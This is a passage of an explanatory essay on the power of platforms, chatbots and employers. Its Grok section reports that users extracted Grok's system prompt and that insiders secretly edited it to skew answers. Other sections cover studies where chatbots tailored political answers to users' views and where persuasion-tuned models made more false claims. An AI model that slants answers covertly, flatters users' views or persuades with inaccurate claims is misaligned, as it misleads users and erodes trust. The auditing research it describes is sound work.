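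Only five justices supported applying this guidance to Texas, and Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called it nonbinding. The majority also did not rule on feeds that respond only to what each user clicks on and apply no standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment would protect a platform that told an AI tool to delete "hateful" posts and let the tool decide what that meant. An owner who deliberately favors some views in a feed may therefore have a stronger constitutional claim than one whose software only responds to clicks. Goldman (2024), a law professor, expected a final ruling on the two laws to take years.

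### The common-carrier argument

Thomas and Alito wanted the lower courts to take seriously the comparison of social media platforms to common carriers, businesses such as railroads and telephone companies that must serve all comers. Thomas had raised the idea in April 2021, in a case about whether Trump could block critics from his Twitter account. He found it odd to treat the account as a public forum when Twitter could delete it at will.

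Platforms resemble carriers in some ways, since they are open to everyone and users find it hard to leave because their friends and audiences are there. Alito also doubted that platforms resemble editors. By his calculation, Facebook and YouTube each handle about 1.3 billion times as much data in a day as one issue of *The New York Times* contains. No person could read even a small part of that, and he asked how anyone could find a common message in it.

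But a telephone company only connects people who want to talk, while a platform with a ranked feed must constantly decide which posts to show each user first. Under Texas's law, it could not consider a post's viewpoint when deciding. Kagan listed posts that platforms would have to stop disfavoring, including ones that support Nazi ideology, encourage teenagers to kill themselves or promote fake cures. Texas's lawyer told the Court that a platform could remove everything about al-Qaeda but not just the posts in its favor, so a platform that wanted to remove the praise would have to remove news reports too.

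This is a practical problem because platforms remove so much material. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in a single quarter of 2021. The Texas law would not have restored all of it, since it made exceptions for illegal speech and some threats. It also let platforms hide posts that a user had asked not to see, which weakens the claim that forced carriage would make platforms unusable. Still, most people never change a default setting, and many would probably leave before they learned how to filter out the abuse.

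The case for requiring a company to carry speech is stronger when the company does not arrange that speech. Kagan suggested that delivering private messages might not count as expression. Renting computers to Parler, as Amazon did, looks more like delivering messages than running a feed, and losing those computers hurt Parler more than losing its place in the app stores. But Texas wrote its law for sites where users post, so it would not have stopped Amazon from dropping Parler.

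### Pressure from officials

A company may also remove a post because of a government decision that the public doesn't see. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials in 2022, alleging that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The First Amendment does bind officials, and in May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that they may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

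A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to throw out an order that had restricted the officials' contacts with platforms. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that the defendants had caused and that a court order could fix. To get an order about future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a particular official's pressure would soon lead a platform to restrict one of them. Because they lacked standing, the majority did not decide whether the officials' pressure had been lawful.

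The plaintiffs could not trace the restrictions on their posts to government pressure. White House officials had pushed the platforms to do more about vaccine misinformation, and the Court accepted that the government had played a part in some decisions. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and they had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications at issue. One plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, came closest to proving a link, but the officials' contacts with the platforms had largely died down by the time she sued. This standard makes quiet pressure hard to challenge, because users can see only that a post is gone, while the company and the government hold the evidence of who asked for its removal.

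The case went back to the trial court and ended in March 2026, after Trump had returned to office. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars three federal bodies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, from threatening five named platforms with punishment to get posts suppressed. It lasts ten years, but it protects only the plaintiffs' own posts and does not cover the White House. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong. The Trump administration gave up little by signing, since the complaint was about its predecessor's conduct and it agreed with the complaint.

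### The platforms pay Trump

Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in July 2021. MPR News' *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025) describes his main argument, that Meta had suspended him under pressure from elected officials and so had acted for the government. Meta's lawyers replied that a few statements by individual members of Congress could not turn a private company's decision into a government one. The argument did badly in court, where a judge dismissed the case against Twitter in 2022.

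Trump then won the 2024 election, and all three companies settled. Meta agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, nine days after his inauguration. X, whose owner was by then working for the administration, reportedly paid about $10 million the next month. YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million in September, and PBS News' *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension* (2025) reports that Trump would contribute $22 million of it to the National Mall's trust and a new White House ballroom.

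Companies often settle weak claims to save time and legal fees, and Meta takes in the $25 million it paid Trump in less than an hour and a half. But the law had, if anything, moved in the platforms' favor since 2021, because the Supreme Court described their moderation as protected expression in *Moody*. Trump's position had changed far more. He now led a government that was suing both Meta and Google for breaking competition law and could help or hurt them in trade disputes abroad. Nobody has shown that he offered them anything or threatened them over these suits. Facebook was able to silence him in January 2021, when he had 13 days left in his term, and its parent company paid him four years later, when he had returned to office. The payments suggest that a platform's power over a politician depends on whether the politician is leaving office or entering it.

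### Going elsewhere

The bans cut Trump off from most of his online audience. He had about 88 million followers on Twitter. A blog he started in May 2021 closed within a month, and Truth Social, the platform his company launched in February 2022, had brought him fewer than 5 million followers by the time Musk reinstated him on Twitter. He still depended on larger companies, because Google kept Truth Social out of its app store until October 2022, when the platform agreed to moderate posts more strictly.

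Trump still had rallies, television and reporters who quoted what he posted. When Twitter let him back, he stayed away for nine months, and in 2024 he won the presidency. A local activist or small business that loses its account usually has no reporters to quote it. Another platform may be little help if it rents its servers from a company that also objects, as Parler's weeks offline showed.

The bans were also highly visible. Twitter published its reasons the same day, and within a year a review board, two state legislatures and several courts had taken up the matter. Changes to Trump's reach inside the feed were far harder to examine. Facebook answered most of the Oversight Board's 46 questions about the case but declined to explain how its feed had affected the visibility of his posts.

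## Grok, and whether a chatbot's answers change opinions

A platform's owner can silence a speaker or bury a post that someone else wrote, while a chatbot's owner also influences the text itself. Elon Musk has both kinds of control, because xAI, the AI company he founded, makes Grok. People use Grok privately in an app, or publicly by tagging it in a post on X, where anyone can read its reply. Musk's power over opinion through Grok depends on how far he can steer its answers and how much those answers affect readers.

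### What changed overnight in 2025

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it.

On May 14, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to posts about unrelated topics such as baseball. Musk, who grew up there, had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had edited Grok's prompt early that morning, without authorization, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who made the edit. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My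 View*, note that the altered prompt never became public, so they could not study it.

The third incident followed a deliberate change by xAI. In June, Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of mainstream media, and in early July he announced an improved version. Its new system prompt instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. Four days later it apologized and blamed outdated code, active for about 16 hours, which had added instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

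According to the company, someone inside it made the February and May changes without permission. If so, one employee was enough to change Grok's answers, whereas someone who wanted to work the same claim into every article in a newspaper would have needed writers and editors to cooperate. Outsiders could not check whether anyone more senior had approved the edits.

Users caught the May and July changes within hours because the replies were public and very strange. A slight change of emphasis would be much harder to notice, since a chatbot's answers already vary from one conversation to the next. Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect such changes. An auditor asks a chatbot the same open-ended questions many times, stores the answers and does the same later. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch and measures how similar the two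 averages are. It then shuffles answers between the batches many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

When the researchers added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's published system prompt, the test detected the change in all 37 trials and gave no false positives in 13 trials without a change. It also worked when they told other models to let a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it. But a typo in a system prompt can also trigger the test, and the test does not show which way the new answers lean. It also needs answers from before the change, which nobody will have if a company slants its chatbot from launch.

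### What changed between versions

Training is a slower way to change a chatbot's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains how answers are scored during training. People rank several of a model's answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict those rankings and uses its predictions to score new answers. The rankers apply the company's written rules and their own judgment, so both help define a good answer about abortion or immigration. Rankers also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which teaches chatbots to agree with users.

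After an early audit found that Grok leaned left, xAI promised in 2023 to make it more neutral. Timoneda cites later work showing that by 2025 Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had shifted to the right.

In July 2026 Timoneda tested Grok 4.3 and five other systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. In the conversations about abortion, a simulated user first revealed a view, anywhere from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, over seven messages of small talk. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They put replies that took no position in a separate category so that declining to answer wouldn't count as a moderate view.

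The six systems behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 percent of its answers and adjusted it to the user, averaging 8.4 with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives. Google's Gemma never took a position. Anthropic's Claude took one in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok declined 85 percent of the time, and when it answered, it averaged about 4 with strong liberals and almost 0 with strong conservatives. All six adapted to the user's taste when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so inability does not explain their restraint on abortion.

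Grok's answers on climate change also shifted toward the views of skeptical users, while those of most other chatbots did not. On a scale where 10 means full agreement with the scientific consensus, its answers scored 9.6 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 with strong skeptics.

Timoneda had already run the same scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, so the two versions can be compared on abortion. When Grok 3 took a position, its answers largely matched the views of whoever was asking, scoring 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers still matched conservatives' views, scoring 3.6 with moderate conservatives and 0.8 with strong ones, but its scores with liberals fell to between 3.9 and 4.7. It was also more likely than Grok 3 to answer conservatives rather than refuse. Counting refusals as neutral hides most of this change, because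 the average then falls only from 5.1 to 4.7.

Some of these averages come from very few answers. Grok 3, for instance, took a position with strong conservatives only twice. Nobody can repeat the February test, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

Timoneda stresses that the comparison shows a change in behavior but not the reason for it. The direction of the change fits Musk's public complaints, but it could also be a side effect of training aimed at something else. The tests of Grok 4.3 used xAI's service for software developers. Companies usually leave their consumer system prompt out of such services, so training probably caused the change rather than a prompt edit, but only xAI can confirm that.

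### An encyclopedia by the same model

xAI has also had its model write an encyclopedia. Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Its articles are public, so researchers can compare them with Wikipedia's line by line. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, did this for biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November.

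They used software that estimates how likely it is that a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia has a sentence about Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signing a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the software rated its author as almost certainly conservative. In February, 89 percent of the Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Only 53 percent of the Democrats' biographies did, and their average rating barely changed.

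The politicians' voting records suggest an explanation for this other than favoritism toward Republicans. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared each biography's slant with how conservatively its subject had voted. More conservative politicians had more conservative-sounding biographies on both sites, but the slant rose about twice as steeply with voting conservatism on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies moved left and the most conservative ones' moved right, in addition to a general shift to the right.

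Koch and Posztos then looked for signs that Grokipedia favored candidates whom Musk had supported. His political action committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million in the 2024 and 2026 elections. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where the PAC spent at least $100,000 had shifted right by 0.172 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. Chance could easily explain the difference, but with so few politicians, the test could rule out only an extra shift more than half as large as the one other Republicans got.

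A model that describes each politician in the language of that politician's supporters would produce this pattern without any order from Musk. The software can't reliably distinguish endorsing a position from describing it, and the researchers did not test whether other companies' models would write the same way. xAI still chose to publish the result, and it has apparently not reviewed readers' edits since about April 2026. Other chatbots can pass on the slant by citing Grokipedia, which AI systems had done about 356,000 times by March.

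The evidence about intent is therefore weaker for Grokipedia and Grok 4.3 than for the February 2025 prompt, which users could read and which contained an instruction to disregard criticism of two named men. Scores and encyclopedia articles are less direct evidence.

### A few minutes with a one-sided chatbot

Slanted answers matter politically only if they affect what people think. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in a December 2025 *Nature* study, using chatbots that openly took sides. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked them to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates and was instructed to be respectful and factual. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot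 Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes and that the chatbot could use each person's written reasons.

Afterward, likely Trump voters who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that likely Harris voters who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved 1.5 points toward Trump, while Smithsonian magazine reports more than two. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had known Trump as a candidate for nine years, which may have made them harder to persuade.

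The 3.9-point shift measures how far preferences moved on the scale, not the percentage of Trump voters who switched sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump, and only people near the middle are likely to vote differently. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". It was still about four times as large as the effect of advertisements researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later, which would leave a little over one point.

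The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and evidence. They became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, and they were more persuasive when discussing policies than a candidate's personality. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

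In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied the features of chatbots one at a time to see which make them more persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The average conversation took nine minutes and was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

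| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | +3.5 |
| Writing at least 12 drafts of each reply and sending the one predicted to persuade best (open models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
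| Giving the chatbot information about the user | +0.4 |

The last row shows that tailoring to each person added less than a point however the researchers did it, although people have worried for years that companies would use personal data to find each voter's weak spot. Further training and better instructions mattered more, and neither requires a larger model. With the drafting method, a small open model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So the largest AI companies will not be the only ones able to build persuasive chatbots, though a political group running one on a laptop would still have to find the audience that those companies already have.

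The persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective features could move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people initially opposed. Such a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual five or six, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

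The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand's explanation is that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of good ones. A company could therefore end up with a less truthful chatbot by training it to persuade, without telling it to lie.

### Chatbots against advertisements and debaters

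Most comparisons between chatbots and campaign advertisements take the figure for advertisements from older experiments on different people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both in the same experiment. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, watch an unrelated video, or talk to a chatbot that made the same case as the first video. Compared with the unrelated video, the political video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

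They had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They used an earlier experiment to estimate the video's effect, and again found that the chatbots did better, with an effect of 13.6 points compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people, writing about 600 words over seven turns in a typical conversation. Advertisers can reach people who would never read that much text.

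In this study and a second one that November, Claude models were the most persuasive of the four chatbots. Grok, whose owner has been the most open about wanting to change its politics, was the least persuasive. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of about 19 percent of participants and Grok 4 changed that of about 12 percent, though the estimates were imprecise. Chen and colleagues also found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to rely on facts. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok but made GPT-5 much less persuasive, so the advice from the British experiments may not hold for newer models.

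In an earlier study from 2025, Chen, Kalla, Le and three other researchers estimated that a campaign using a chatbot would spend between $48 and roughly $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to talk to it. Traditional methods cost $100 per persuaded voter, but campaigns could expand them much more easily because few people will agree to chat with a campaign's chatbot. The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, since its users start the conversations themselves.

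Human persuaders no longer have a clear advantage in written argument either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, among them the top performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The contest took place in text, which favors whoever can produce relevant facts fastest, and it did not measure the advantages that a debater has on stage or a friend has in person.

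### When people resist

The people in these experiments had signed up for a survey, usually for pay, and stayed to the end of a political argument. Outside an experiment, they could close the chat. They would also hear from opponents, friends and the news, which could weaken any effect the chatbot had. Ethan Porter, a researcher quoted by Smithsonian magazine, expects it to be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots. Campaigns are nonetheless reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

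The participants in the election experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested how much such knowledge matters. Before a conversation, some people read a short warning that companies or others can prompt a language model to persuade, and that it may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one of which used Grok 4.5, the warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Telling them which side the chatbot would take made no further difference, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

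Suspicion of political bias has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The message reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. Those who had read it wrote more and argued back.

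Politicians can therefore weaken a chatbot's influence by calling it biased, whether or not the accusation is true. The chatbot in this experiment, for example, was defending what most economists believe. Trump and Musk have made this accusation against chatbots they consider "woke", and Musk's statements about Grok may similarly have made some liberals wary of it.

All this makes the 3.9-point figure hard to apply to a company that secretly slants its chatbot. People might have moved further if they had met the same arguments in an answer they thought was neutral, because they would have had no reason to be on guard. But a company trying to avoid detection could not argue as openly as these chatbots did, so its answers would have to be milder, and many users would never ask about politics. A realistic test, which none of these experiments ran, would randomly give people ordinary chatbots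 with slightly different system prompts and follow them for months, as researchers have done with feeds.

### Why the numbers cannot settle which is stronger

Lin's 3.9 points and the 4.7 points that Gauthier and colleagues found on X measure different things, so the larger figure is not evidence that a feed is more powerful than a chatbot. Lin's figure is an average movement along a scale of preference between two candidates, while the figure from X is a difference in the share of people who gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important. Converting one into the other would require knowing how many people were close to changing their answer.

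The conditions also differed. Lin's participants spent about six minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and the researchers measured the result immediately. The participants on X used an ordinary commercial feed for about seven weeks, and as far as outsiders know, nobody had instructed its algorithm to persuade them of anything. The chatbot result shows what deliberate persuasion can achieve with someone who is paying attention, while the feed result is closer to what happens in normal use. A single conversation may change a person's opinions more than an evening of scrolling, but the feed may still have more influence over a year if the person scrolls every day and rarely asks a chatbot about politics.

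### What outsiders can see

Other people can usually find the posts in someone's feed and reply to them or debunk them, even if they cannot see who was shown them. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private, and may base it on what that user has already revealed. Two people who ask the same question can get opposite answers without either knowing. Timoneda points out that someone who gets a refusal also cannot know that another user got an opinion.

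Auditors can question a chatbot directly, thousands of times, which is easier than reconstructing somebody's social media feed. But they learn only how it treats the users they invent. They cannot sample its conversations with real people, which may stretch over months and include details that no script would. Some companies publish their system prompts or written rules, but these don't show what a chatbot told a particular voter. Researchers may get some data about ChatGPT under EU law.

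The public might not have learned about the May 2025 incident so quickly if Grok had worked only in a private app, where each user would have seen one strange answer and might have taken it for an ordinary error. Because Grok replied publicly on X, thousands of people could see that it was giving the same odd reply to everyone.

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei warned that AI companies are themselves a risk, because some have daily contact with many millions of people and could use their products to "brainwash" users. Amodei runs one of these companies, Anthropic, and admitted that this made the warning awkward. He knows better than most people what such a company could do, but he also has a commercial interest in seeming more trustworthy than his competitors.

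The experiments support a milder version of his warning. Companies can train chatbots to be more persuasive, and few outsiders would see the effect on real users. But the effects of a single conversation are modest and partly fade, and people resist once they suspect a motive. None of this research shows that a company has deliberately tried to change its users' politics on a large scale. However, a company can evidently give its chatbot a political pattern it says it does not want. In Timoneda's audit, Anthropic's Claude was among the chatbots that treated users differently according to their politics, although Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed.

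## Employers: automated management and workers' bargaining power

Feeds and chatbots affect people mainly through what they read, but an employer has more direct power over the people it pays. Workers have some power in return, because the employer loses output when they quit or strike. AI can weaken workers in two ways. Software can make supervision cheaper by assigning, scoring, paying and dismissing people with little help from managers. AI can also do some of the work, so the employer loses less when people quit or strike. Either can happen without the other. Uber supervises its drivers largely by software but still needs a driver for most rides, while a software company might need fewer programmers and hardly supervise those it keeps.

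### Supervision by software

Software can monitor far more workers than a human supervisor can, and monitoring a hundred thousand costs little more than monitoring a thousand. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines algorithmic management as the use of software, including AI, to automate all or part of what managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. Ride and delivery apps have automated management the most. A delivery app offers a courier a job, tracks how long it takes and collects the customer's rating, and these records can affect which jobs the courier gets next. If the ratings fall too low, the software may close the courier's account.

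In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for this kind of dismissal. Without any human involvement, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low ratings (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). A French human rights group had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber called the fine disproportionate and will challenge it (Gore-Langton, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026). The company also said that its current policies include human review and that it no longer permanently closes accounts by software alone.

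Donald Trump lost an audience when Twitter closed his account, but drivers stop earning the day Uber closes theirs. EU privacy law already barred companies from leaving decisions with such serious effects to software alone, yet six years passed between the complaint and the fine.

The software also deactivates workers by mistake. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of app workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on self-reports, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The threat of deactivation also affects drivers who keep their accounts. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they considered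 unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

Software can penalize strikers without a manager deciding to punish them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized couriers, because its system reduced their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The effect was similar to demotion in a social media feed, since couriers who went on strike were not dismissed but had a worse choice of shifts.

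Uber and Deliveroo didn't need language models to automate management. The Uber investigation covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), and nearly all of that period predates ChatGPT. Newer AI can also assess emails, reports and phone calls, so it could extend automated management to jobs that a timer and a star rating can't measure. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, writes that a growing number of companies try to monitor or predict their workers' emotions.

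### What a strike costs

Suppose a company sells $100,000 worth of work a day and pays its staff $30,000. If everyone strikes, the company loses all its sales but saves the wages, so it is $70,000 a day worse off. Now suppose AI can produce 60 percent of the output without any staff. In a full strike, the company then loses only $40,000 in sales and still saves $30,000 in wages, so it is $10,000 a day worse off. The strikers lose as much pay as before, but the company can hold out far longer.

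Threatening to quit becomes less effective for the same reason. If AI can cover most of a job for a few months, the employer has less need to match a rival's offer and more time to find a replacement.

The example assumes that every part of the output is equally easy to do without. If the 40 percent that still needs people includes a step that everything else depends on, such as a safety check that only three engineers are qualified to do, a strike by those three stops the whole company. The example also assumes that total output stays fixed. If AI raised sales to $250,000 a day with the same staff, that 40 percent would be worth $100,000, and a strike would cost as much in daily sales as it would have before AI.

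Finished software keeps running for a while after its programmers walk out, with or without AI, but an AI system that nobody checks may make errors that build up over time. The employer also comes to depend on an AI supplier, which can raise its prices or cut off service. The outcome of many strikes depends on things other than output, such as labor law, savings and public sympathy.

### Evidence from programmers

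Programming is a good test of the example because developers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

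Developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers found a change of only about 9 percent tied to the date of the order. Output rose when each developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use, which suggests that the tools mattered more than the pressure.

Part of the gain may have come from longer hours. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The study also covered only one company, and the researchers lacked the records to tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

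If AI doubles developers' output, either the company or the developers could gain bargaining power. The company might need only half as many developers to produce the old amount, or it might lose twice as much output whenever one leaves. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the work still needs a person.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and data on when those developers used AI. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who had not, and compared how the two groups' work changed. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a programmer's lines. The total gain reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.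 But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases. The number of new apps on app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that value, if AI work became 10 percent cheaper relative to human work, companies would increase their ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5 percent. In economists' standard constant-elasticity formula, any value below 1 also means that output falls to zero without human effort, however much AI a company has. Under that formula, a full strike by developers would stop all releases, so the company in the strike example could not produce its 60 percent.

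That extrapolates far beyond the normal working conditions on which the estimate is based. Companies might find shortcuts during a strike, and agents released since the study appeared in May 2026 may need less help. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Still, the study is evidence that programmers as a group kept much of their leverage even as AI wrote far more of the code.

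The people who check the code probably have most of that leverage. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Beginners whose main job was writing simple code are in a weaker position.

### The missing office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in US white-collar employment to 2026, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual figure was 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

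The gap alone is not enough to identify its cause, since anything that has slowed office hiring since 2019 would widen it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring boom. The reversal alone should only have returned employment to the old trend, so it does not easily explain a fall below it. But a trend drawn from the years before 2020 may also have been too high for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an aging population.

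Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners' tasks, although those industries may have been more sensitive to interest rates. AI probably explains some of the 1.5 million missing jobs, but nobody has shown how many.

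The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Employed workers lose bargaining power too, because their threat to quit is credible only if they can find another job. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that "tighter job markets give workers options" and wants governments to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A company that shrinks by leaving posts empty also avoids an open fight over layoffs, and the people it would have hired are not union members there.

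### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted a law on automated management, the Platform Work Directive, in 2024. The "platforms" in its title are companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organize paid work through an app, not social media services. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms.

If an app company controls how people work, EU law presumes that they are its employees unless the company proves otherwise. Employees have rights that freelancers lack, such as the minimum wage, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly class one in five app workers as freelancers. A company of any size that uses automated systems to manage workers must tell them how the systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)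 reports that workers can also contest important decisions and have a person review them.

The law also requires companies to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and to provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another. Without that channel, couriers who know each other only through an app would find it hard to plan a strike, or even to discover that the software had penalized them all for an earlier strike.

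A directive requires governments to pass national laws, and workers generally cannot use it against a private company until their government has done so. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of December 2, 2026. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on these workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions expect some governments to weaken their existing labor laws when they implement the directive. The EU's top court can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a law to protect whistleblowers.

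Germany had not published a draft of this law either. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting in German food delivery as a further problem. When a courier formally works for a small intermediary, the company that runs the app can deny being the employer. They support a proposal by the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make delivery companies employ couriers directly.

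### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

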